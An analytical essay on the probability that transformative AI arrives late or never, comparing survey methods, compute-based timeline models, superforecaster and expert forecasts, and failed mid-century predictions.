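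A gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent a chance that the milestone is never reached. Respondents could write "never" instead of a number of years, and AI Impacts recorded this as 100 million years. If someone writes "never" for the 90% point, no reasonable gamma curve can stay at or below 90% for 100 million years and still match their other two answers, so the fit has to ignore the "never".

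Few respondents wrote "never". The average answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was about 457,000 years, so at most about one respondent in 200 can have had "never" recorded as 100 million years. The others may still have thought it possible, since someone who gives "never" a 5% chance can still name a year for 90%, the highest probability the survey asks about.

As an illustration, the next table shows three curves fitted to the researcher's fixed-probabilities answers by the same least-squares method. The third curve assigns 5% to "never" and spreads the other 95% along a gamma curve.

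| Curve | Probability at 5, 20 and 50 years | After 2050 | After 2100 | After 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 10%, 50%, 90% | 35% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Lognormal | 7%, 53%, 87% | 34% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Gamma with 5% for "never" | 9%, 51%, 88% | 35% | 6% | 5% |

The plain gamma fits her answers best, but the other two curves are off by only one to three percentage points, and people who answer in round numbers probably don't know their own beliefs that precisely. The three curves give similar results for 2050 because it lies between her answers. For 2100 they differ by a factor of almost three, and for 2150 by a factor of about forty.

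Her fixed-years answers produce much thicker tails. A gamma curve fitted to them puts 22% of the probability after 2100, and a lognormal puts 28% there. In this example, changing the question wording multiplies the probability after 2100 by five to ten, while switching from a gamma to a lognormal at most roughly doubles it.

For the foundation with a programme whose benefits begin in 2060, the choice of curve hardly matters. The chance that HLMI has not arrived by then is 21% or 22% with fixed probabilities, depending on the curve, and 52% with fixed years on either curve. A better curve would not help the foundation choose between the two question wordings.

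### How much of the tail is belief

At least in the fixed-years framing, some of the tail is visible before anyone fits a curve. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI an average chance of 55% within 40 years, which leaves 45% for dates after 2063 or never. They gave full automation 25% within 50 years, which leaves 75% for dates after 2073 or never.

Whether the probability placed after 2100 reflects respondents' beliefs depends on the milestone. For full automation, the median fixed-probabilities answers were 40, 70 and 100 years, which put the 50% point in 2093 and the 90% point in 2123. Because 2100 falls between these dates, any smooth curve would leave roughly 40% after that year, and that share can fairly count as respondents' belief.

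For HLMI, the published 2023 curve doesn't reach 80% until 2110, so it leaves slightly more than 20% after 2100. Part of that tail reflects what respondents believe, because at least 15% of those given fixed probabilities put the 90% point a century or more away. But the half of the sample given fixed years gave no probabilities for dates after 2063, so its contribution after 2100 is all extrapolation. The 20% figure is best read as a rough guess by the surveyed researchers, extended by a formula they never saw. The curve's zero probability that HLMI never arrives comes entirely from the formula.

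In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies to critics. Her team tested the questions on people who talked through their reasoning. It deliberately varied the wording to see whether this affected the answers, and when it did, the team kept all the versions and reported the differences. Grace also defends the sample, noting that the 2023 response rate of 15% was well above the 4% in a similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, and that on average 96% of people who saw a question answered it.

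Her team found that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and that those who did reply expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the other respondents. This bias would make the tail slightly too thick.

These points answer the criticism that the survey was carelessly done or that only enthusiasts responded. The questions have also hardly changed between rounds, so the move in the HLMI date from 2061 to 2042 probably reflects a real change of opinion. But a good sample can't show whether 17 or 34 years is closer to what respondents believe, and AI Impacts doesn't claim it can. Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

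In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues similarly argue that if small changes in wording can move the answers this far, even the aggregate may not be an accurate guide. They cite an extreme case from a study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for rare events. AI researchers are probably more used to working with probabilities, but such effects could still distort a number as small as a probability of a few per cent for "never". A survey meant to measure it would need to ask about it directly and in more than one way.

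## How timeline models produce late arrival

In a timeline model, unlike in a survey, the right tail follows from assumptions that a reader can inspect and change. Most of these models assume that AI progress depends largely on compute, the amount of computation used to train a system, and estimate when developers will have enough of it.

### Compute needed and compute available

Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI would take, so modellers start with a probability distribution over the amount needed. They then project how much compute developers will have each year. Most project "effective compute", which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a new method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles it. In the model, transformative AI arrives when the compute available first reaches the amount needed.

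The possible compute requirements differ so widely that modellers measure them in factors of ten. Let A(t) be the number of factors of ten by which effective compute has grown by year t, and let F(x) be the probability that growth of x factors of ten is enough. The probability of arrival by year t is then F(A(t)), and the survival probability S(t) is 1 − F(A(t)). S(t) falls quickly while effective compute grows fast through the range where the requirement probably lies. It levels off when growth slows, or when the remaining possible requirements are far above the compute already reached.

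Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the start of 2026 a modeller thinks the requirement is equally likely to fall in each of the next eight factors of ten, and that effective compute grows tenfold each year. Each year then covers an eighth of the probability, and the whole range is covered by the start of 2034.

Now suppose that growth drops to a tenth of its old rate at the start of 2030. Effective compute has grown by four factors of ten by then, which leaves a 50% probability that AI hasn't arrived. The next twenty years add only two more factors of ten, so 25% remains after 2050. The modeller's estimate of how much compute AI needs hasn't changed. The table shows variations on this example, where "slowdown" means the same drop in 2030.

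| Assumptions in the illustration | After 2050 | After 2060 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight factors of ten, steady growth | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Twelve factors of ten, steady growth | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight factors of ten, slowdown | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| Twelve factors of ten, slowdown | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Eight factors of ten, slowdown, and a 10% chance that the model is wrong and AI does not arrive this century | 33% | 21% | 10% |

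Raising the requirement by four factors of ten adds nothing to the late tail while growth stays fast, because it delays arrival by only four years. After a slowdown, the same increase doubles the chance of arrival after 2050. With eight factors of ten, the range ends in 2070 even after the slowdown, so the entire 10% chance of arrival after 2100 comes from the allowance for error in the model.

The result also depends heavily on how much growth slows. If growth fell to a fifth of its old rate instead of a tenth, twenty years would add four factors of ten, and no probability would remain after 2050.

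### Biological anchors and the Direct Approach

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind at Open Philanthropy in 2020. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky reduces it to two questions: how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things humans do, and when that would be cheap enough for someone to try it. Cotra estimated the training requirement from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low.

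She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until it reached about 1% of GDP, then only as fast as the largest national economy, at about 3% a year. She limited how far better algorithms could reduce the compute requirement, allowing about a hundredfold reduction by 2100 for the anchor based on the computation a brain does in one lifetime.

Cotra's best-guess model gave about a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, which left 54% for later dates or never. Karnofsky notes that nearly every version of the model gave a high probability for this century. But the model reserves 10% for larger compute requirements, so if those stay out of reach, the probability by 2100 can't exceed 90%. Cotra's overall median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

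Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023, kept the same structure but estimated the requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how a model's performance improves with training compute. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the model with Epoch's default inputs and then with inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose 169 participants had predicted AI spending and algorithmic progress. The late-arrival figures below are 100% minus their results.

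| Inputs to the Direct Approach | Median | After 2050 | After 2070 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults | 2036 | 30% | 24% | 20% |
| Tournament experts | 2052 | 51% | 35% | 26% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2065 | 62% | 47% | 34% |

Even with Epoch's default inputs, which give a median of 2036, the model assigns a 20% chance to arrival after 2100 or never. The cumulative probability rises by only ten percentage points between 2050 and 2100, as expected if growth in compute has mostly ended and the remaining requirements are very large. Epoch described the defaults as an extrapolation of past trends, not its staff's overall view.

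Yearly growth in spending contributed most to the differences among the three rows. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. Cotra's biological anchors model is at least as sensitive to such inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the tournament's median forecasts into it and got a median of about 2090, mainly because the forecasters expected computing to get cheaper more slowly and spending to grow more slowly.

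So far, inputs that assume slow progress have been inaccurate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews a later compute-based model by Tom Davidson, which predicted AGI in 2040 with his original settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with updated inputs the model's median is the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is good evidence against the superforecasters' spending path for the 2020s, but much weaker evidence about the 2040s, when Cotra's cap on spending would matter most.

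### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project estimates the compute requirement from current AI systems instead of from the brain. The first milestone in its model is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's human programmers. In the December 2025 version, the group extended METR's trend in the length of software task that AI can complete, guessed what length would correspond to an automated coder, and converted that length into effective compute. The model then runs many simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

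A simulation produces a late date when it combines a very long required task length, doublings of task length that don't get easier, and compute growth that slows early because of limits on chips, investment or energy. One of these inputs alone can be enough to produce a late date. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, changing whether doublings get easier can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

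With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He then adjusted both for things the model leaves out, mainly possible errors in the model itself and a shortage of training data. This moved the median less than two years, to mid-2032, but moved the 90th percentile 23 years, to 2085. Lognormal curves fitted to each pair of values give about a 15% chance of arrival after 2050 before his adjustments and 22% after them. The chance of arrival after 2100 roughly doubles, from about 4% to 8%.

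His caution had some basis. When the group corrected how its previous model handled AI's contribution to research, along with some other inputs, its median for a similar milestone became about five years later, a larger shift than new evidence had caused. The group also says it "wouldn't dream" of confidently extending the METR trend for thirty years, although some simulations run past 2050. The upper percentiles therefore come from the years where the modellers trust their equations least. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test the core assumptions of such models as rigorously as they would test a climate model.

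Kokotajlo handled model error differently, keeping the model's median but widening the distribution in both directions. This gave him a 6% chance that there is still no AGI in 2050, a little below the 10% that Ord quotes for him.

Lifland's percentiles are for automated coding, not transformative AI. In December, he gave a 40% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take three years or more, so his distribution for transformative AI should be somewhat later.

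In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. For a simple version, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was then 2, that the requirement was 20, and that the excess over 1 would double every five months. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

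This simple version produces almost no late tail. If present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the excess would need about nine doublings and the date would move to 2030. If each doubling also took a full year, the date would move to 2035. For the date to fall after 2050, the trend would have to slow.

All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. Their agreement is a weaker check on the tail, because the full model passes all three estimates through the same projection of compute. Brendan Halstead, another of the modellers, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, mostly to account for factors the model might have missed. This raised the chance of arrival after January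 2035 from just over 10% to 20%.

The August update also stated that the forecasts assume progress will be as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the group had already assumed this, although their documentation implied otherwise. The current percentiles therefore exclude late arrival caused by a treaty or strict regulation.

### Whether growth will slow, and whether AI can make up for it

Ord expects compute to grow more slowly. In his conversation with Wiblin, he pointed out that some of the past growth came from companies spending more and from redirecting existing chip capacity to AI. Companies can't keep increasing their budgets at that rate, and once AI uses all the existing capacity, further growth will require new factories. He also expects a shortage of data, since a year's new books and papers add little to what developers already have. He thinks that if scaling hasn't produced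 extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need new ideas that more compute won't provide.

Erdil makes a similar argument about compute. He adds that AI researchers could not easily overcome a shortage by reasoning alone, because they would need compute to run experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) turns this point into a model. The length of tasks AI can complete depends on training compute and on algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also use compute. Given that both compute and task length have grown at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of task length. The result assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms at an accelerating pace without more compute. Many people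 with short timelines think one could happen.

Kwa's model is the most direct reply. It has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures model, and he built it in about 15 hours. Research output in any year is

(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that remain, so when f reaches 99% their labour goes a hundred times as far. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. A further exponent, β, sets how much harder each improvement in algorithms becomes as algorithms get better.

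Kwa's model includes a slowdown in the growth of compute and the human workforce. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then doubles in 2030, and its growth rate gradually falls to 25% a year by 2058. Workforce growth drops to 10% a year after 2029. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in 2032. To get a date after 2036, Kwa has to assume both that algorithms become much harder to improve and that automation responds slowly to better AI. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody deliberately slows it.

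The reply works well against a gradual slowdown. In Kwa's model, effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year, slightly faster than in the eight-factor illustration. If the illustration used his path for compute from 2030 and assumed no improvement in algorithms after that, the range would still run out in about 2046. For 25% of the probability to remain after 2050, effective compute, including any gains from algorithms, could grow by only about 26% a year from 2030. Under the proportional rule, raw compute growth would have to fall from 160% a year to about 10%.

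Kwa's model gives much less support to the idea that AI-run research could make up for a halt in compute growth. With his range for α, multiplying labour by a hundred multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5. Each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the next improvement two to ten times harder. For all the values he allows, this growing difficulty outweighs the benefit of further automation, so if compute and staff were frozen, progress would slow however much of the work AI took over.

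He left out research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, which could change this because better taste gets more from the same compute. The AI Futures model includes it. In the December version's median case, each doubling of research speed from taste alone took 20% longer than the previous one, so the process would fade without more compute. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster. Whether AI can offset a severe slowdown depends largely on which case is closer to the truth, and the group calls the process very poorly understood.

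Economic growth could also keep compute growing. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's later model, which links investment to effective compute and effective compute to the automation of work. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for further investment. Neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures model includes this loop. The loop would do most to sustain compute growth if AI were already doing much of the economy's work when the limits on chips and spending arrived.

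### What happened in 2026

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the view that AI will speed up research. The AI Futures Project cites surveys at Anthropic in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. The September figure came from some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. METR also reported in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which supports the view that AI speeds up research.

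In the illustration with eight factors of ten, doubling the slow growth after 2030 is enough to remove the whole 25% chance of arrival after 2050. But AI is now helping researchers whose compute is still growing quickly. If experiments are the bottleneck, the same AI would help less once compute became scarce, and nothing observed in 2026 tests whether it would.

Funding for compute has not run out either. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. In August the group expected this to fall to between fivefold and sevenfold, and Halstead expected more investment in AI infrastructure than he had in December. Continued funding makes an early slowdown less likely, but a company that has already multiplied its spending has less room to do so again.

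The task-length trend also held up. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that its recent acceleration came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. He expected growth to slow once that training used most of the available compute. By April, he and Lifland had instead shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, revisits a month-old forecast that already looked too low. The forecast was that the best system would handle 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, up from about five hours.

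Naam's figures showing slower growth at OpenAI are the main evidence on the other side. Even if they're right, they don't show whether growth is slowing because of compute, data or the difficulty of real tasks. The cause matters for late arrival because a shortage of compute could ease as factories open, while a missing idea could hold AI back through years of rapid growth in compute.

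## Why superforecasters gave later dates than AI experts, and whether they still do

The timeline models above mostly leave out wars, recessions and deliberate slowdowns. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament raised all three as reasons advanced AI might come late, and the superforecasters among them gave much later dates than the experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. If that record means they can judge AI better than the experts can, the experts' forecasts give too little probability to late arrival.

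### The tournament and the survey that followed

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other risks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so the long-run questions used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

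As a proxy for AGI, forecasters in the tournament predicted whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. They also predicted when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The institute called such a system "advanced AI".

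After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, participants filled in a survey without teamwork or rewards for accuracy. Its definition of AGI required cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by other means. The table gives median answers, and the respondents in its last column are a subset of those in the column before it.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
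|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number answering about Bostrom | 27 to 32 | 12 to 15 | 5 |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that date | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |
| Number answering about "advanced AI" | 32 to 34 | 23 to 24 | 9 |
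| Survey: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Survey: world economy grows over 15% in one year by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Number answering the survey questions | 78 | 58 to 59 | 23 |

On the Bostrom question, superforecasters and experts disagreed mostly about the years before 2050. Superforecasters gave a 79.5% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050 or never, and experts gave 54.5%. For after 2100 or never, the figures were about 25% and 15%. If AGI had not arrived by 2050, the superforecasters' answers imply a 68% chance that it would arrive by 2100, compared with 72% for the experts'.

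During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question shrank by 42%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers tripled. Only five AI experts answered the question, so a single expert changing their answer could have caused the tripling.

Both groups' forecasts had a much thicker tail in the later survey. Interpolating linearly between the superforecasters' Bostrom answers for 2050 and 2100 gives 42% by 2070, compared with 13% in the survey. For all experts, the figures are 61% and 25%. Each group's forecast therefore fell by about 30 points or more when the question changed, which is larger than the gap between the groups (19 points on the Bostrom question and 12 in the survey). Some of the fall may be because different people answered, since more than twice as many superforecasters took the survey.

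The survey answers also contradicted one another. The median expert gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so by 2100. Among superforecasters, about 26% gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years. Answers this inconsistent can show that one group expected later dates, but they aren't precise enough to estimate the size of the tail.

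### Did the superforecasters lack knowledge?

Critics of the tournament suspected that its participants did not know enough about AI. Alexander thought many had barely encountered the arguments about AI risk before. Peter McCluskey, a participant, said he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although the institute's expert sample included published researchers from leading AI laboratories.

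In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether more contact would bring the two sides closer to agreement. In April and May 2023 they recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who worried about AI. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics received a reading list on AI risk, and most attended sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Members of the two groups also met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views.

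The two camps hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after GPT-4. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the original tournament did not materially move either side.

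Each camp could state the other's case well, so unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains little of their disagreement about risk. A lack of technical knowledge could still have affected the dates. One sceptic wrote, in answer to a question about the price of computing, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here". *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's medians with Epoch AI's estimates. The superforecasters put current spending on AI training at $35 million, while the experts and Epoch both put it at $60 million. The superforecasters' range for yearly gains from better algorithms was about 23% to 58%, compared with 41% to 70% for the experts and 62% to almost 350% for Epoch.

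The experts knew more about current spending, but their expectations for algorithms were much closer to the superforecasters' than to Epoch's. The expert group included specialists in risks other than AI, so people who work on AI might have done better. Even so, a lack of technical knowledge seems to be at most a partial explanation for the superforecasters' later dates.

### Base rates, long arguments and strict definitions

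A better-supported explanation is that the camps started from different assumptions about how the world changes. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both camps used base rates, or the frequency of similar events in the past, but disagreed about which events were similar.

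The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, and they did not defer to people who already believed in the danger. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered a question on this said their own forecast would not change if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk.

This distrust had less effect on their forecasts of AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The two camps therefore had almost the same tail after 2100 for a demanding level of ability. They differed enormously about its effects:

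- The sceptics' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in one year by 2070 was 2%, against 43% for the worried camp. The highest sceptic was below the lowest worried participant.
- The median date at which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for sceptics and 2045 for the others. Three sceptics answered "never".
- Sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4% in the other camp.

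The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people even after AI could do 95% of cognitive work, and that robots would lag behind. They also thought high costs or a collective decision might limit deployment. A forecaster who reasons this way will give late dates for transformative AI but fairly early dates for AGI.

Strict reading of definitions may thicken the right tail of everyone's forecasts, but there is little sign that it caused the gap between superforecasters and experts. A superforecaster who reads the definition strictly may give a low probability to "fully substitutable for human labour" because she can imagine one job that AI can't do. But the survey's definition could also be met by a transformation as profound as full substitution would bring, and superforecasters still gave about half the experts' figure. The change of question also lowered the experts'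 forecasts at least as much as the superforecasters'.

### Which experts the institute asked

The tournament's experts included researchers who study existential risk at think tanks. People who think AI may transform the world soon have more reason to choose that work, so the sample may have leaned towards early dates. In the debate study, the organisers deliberately selected two camps that disagreed. They found the worried camp through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism community.

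The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, draws its experts from a wider range of fields. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between these experts and superforecasters, and no systematic differences between types of expert. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

This fits the idea that selection had widened the gap in 2022. But by late 2025 the superforecasters had also seen three more years of AI progress, and the panel can't separate the two effects.

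### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about scores on standard language model tests, and the fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

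| AI question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to reach Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025.

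Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts may simply have expected faster progress in technology generally, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, so the superforecasters' assumption of slow change was reasonable for many of the questions, although it was wrong for AI.

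The AI results should shift a reader's trust towards the experts, but this shrinks the tail only modestly. Suppose she trusted both groups equally in 2022 and averaged their Bostrom forecasts, which gives a 67% chance that AGI arrives after 2050 or never. The four AI questions all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so she treats them as a single test, on which the experts' average probability was 2.5 times the superforecasters'. She now gives the experts 72% of the weight, and her figure falls to 62%. If she ignored the superforecasters altogether, it would still be 54.5%.

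Both groups were surprised, which probably matters more. It is a reason to move even the experts' dates earlier, though four questions about the near future can't show how far. The institute also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on risks by 2100. The Bostrom question will test timelines more directly in 2030, when either the AI experts' 9% or the superforecasters' 1% will look better.

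### The gap in 2026

By spring 2026, superforecasters' dates for AGI were slightly earlier than experts'. In LEAP's eighth wave, both groups put the probability of AGI this century at 80%. If AGI arrives, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected.

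If the superforecasters' later dates are spaced like the experts', their probability of AGI after 2050 or never is about 56%, down from 79.5% in the tournament. The experts' figure rose from 54.5% to about 60% despite four years of rapid progress, probably because LEAP chose its experts more broadly and used a demanding definition of AGI. The superforecasters' forecast moved much earlier even though they faced the same new definition.

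The two groups have also moved closer on AI's effects. LEAP asked in mid-2025, and again nine months later, how high AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap by about half. Superforecasters still gave the top two levels slightly less probability than experts did (31.5% against 35%), but they were more worried about harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster in the next wave gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the median expert gave 62%.

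Doubt that AI will transform the economy, which set the sceptics apart in 2023, is now common among experts too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Even in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, experts expected growth of around 4%.

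Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between groups. Experts' forecasts for the long-run economy differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A forecast of 4% growth does not rule out a transformation, since the forecaster may still see some chance of much faster growth, and AI could transform science before the effects showed up in GDP. But such forecasts do suggest that many experts would put substantial probability on transformative AI arriving late, even if they expected AGI soon.

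The old gap is therefore no longer a reason to put more probability on late AGI dates than the experts do. For the foundation whose programme begins to produce benefits in 2060, straight-line estimates from the tournament give a 69% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then using the superforecasters' answers, and 47% using the experts'. The LEAP answers give about 43% for superforecasters and 47% for experts. These probabilities are still large, but the LEAP survey preceded the model releases of mid-2026, and the superforecasters had already revised their view of AI's impact considerably in the nine months before the survey.

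## What past failed predictions of human-level AI say about the tail

The 2022 tournament covers only a few years, but people have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s. It has not arrived by any of the predicted dates that have already passed, at least on the demanding definitions most forecasters had in mind. Sceptics often cite this history as a reason to think today's forecasts are too early as well.

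### What the early researchers predicted

On November 14, 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". In the same talk, published in Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

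Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original statements in an Open Philanthropy study of past AI forecasts. The table lists the main ones. I. J. Good was a mathematician and cryptologist, and Marvin Minsky was one of the founders of AI.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | Machines will handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future" | None given |
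| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines smarter than Newton, followed by an explosion in science | 1978 |
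| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not, in the twentieth century | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Roughly the 1990s |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years | 1984 to 2004 |

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI in 1960, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some problem solving and face-to-face service. But comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so people could keep those jobs even if machines were able to do them. Read literally, Simon's forecast failed in 1980.

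The most extravagant quotation from the period is probably unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that such a machine would take anywhere from four to four hundred years, though Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying this before 1977.

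Other researchers were much less optimistic. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Most early AI papers gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to publish their views.

The only survey from the period fits this suggestion. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. By Muehlhauser's account, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three-quarters of these predictions had not yet proved wrong. The 50-year dates passed in 2022, so only the 42% who expected it to take more than 50 years could still be right.

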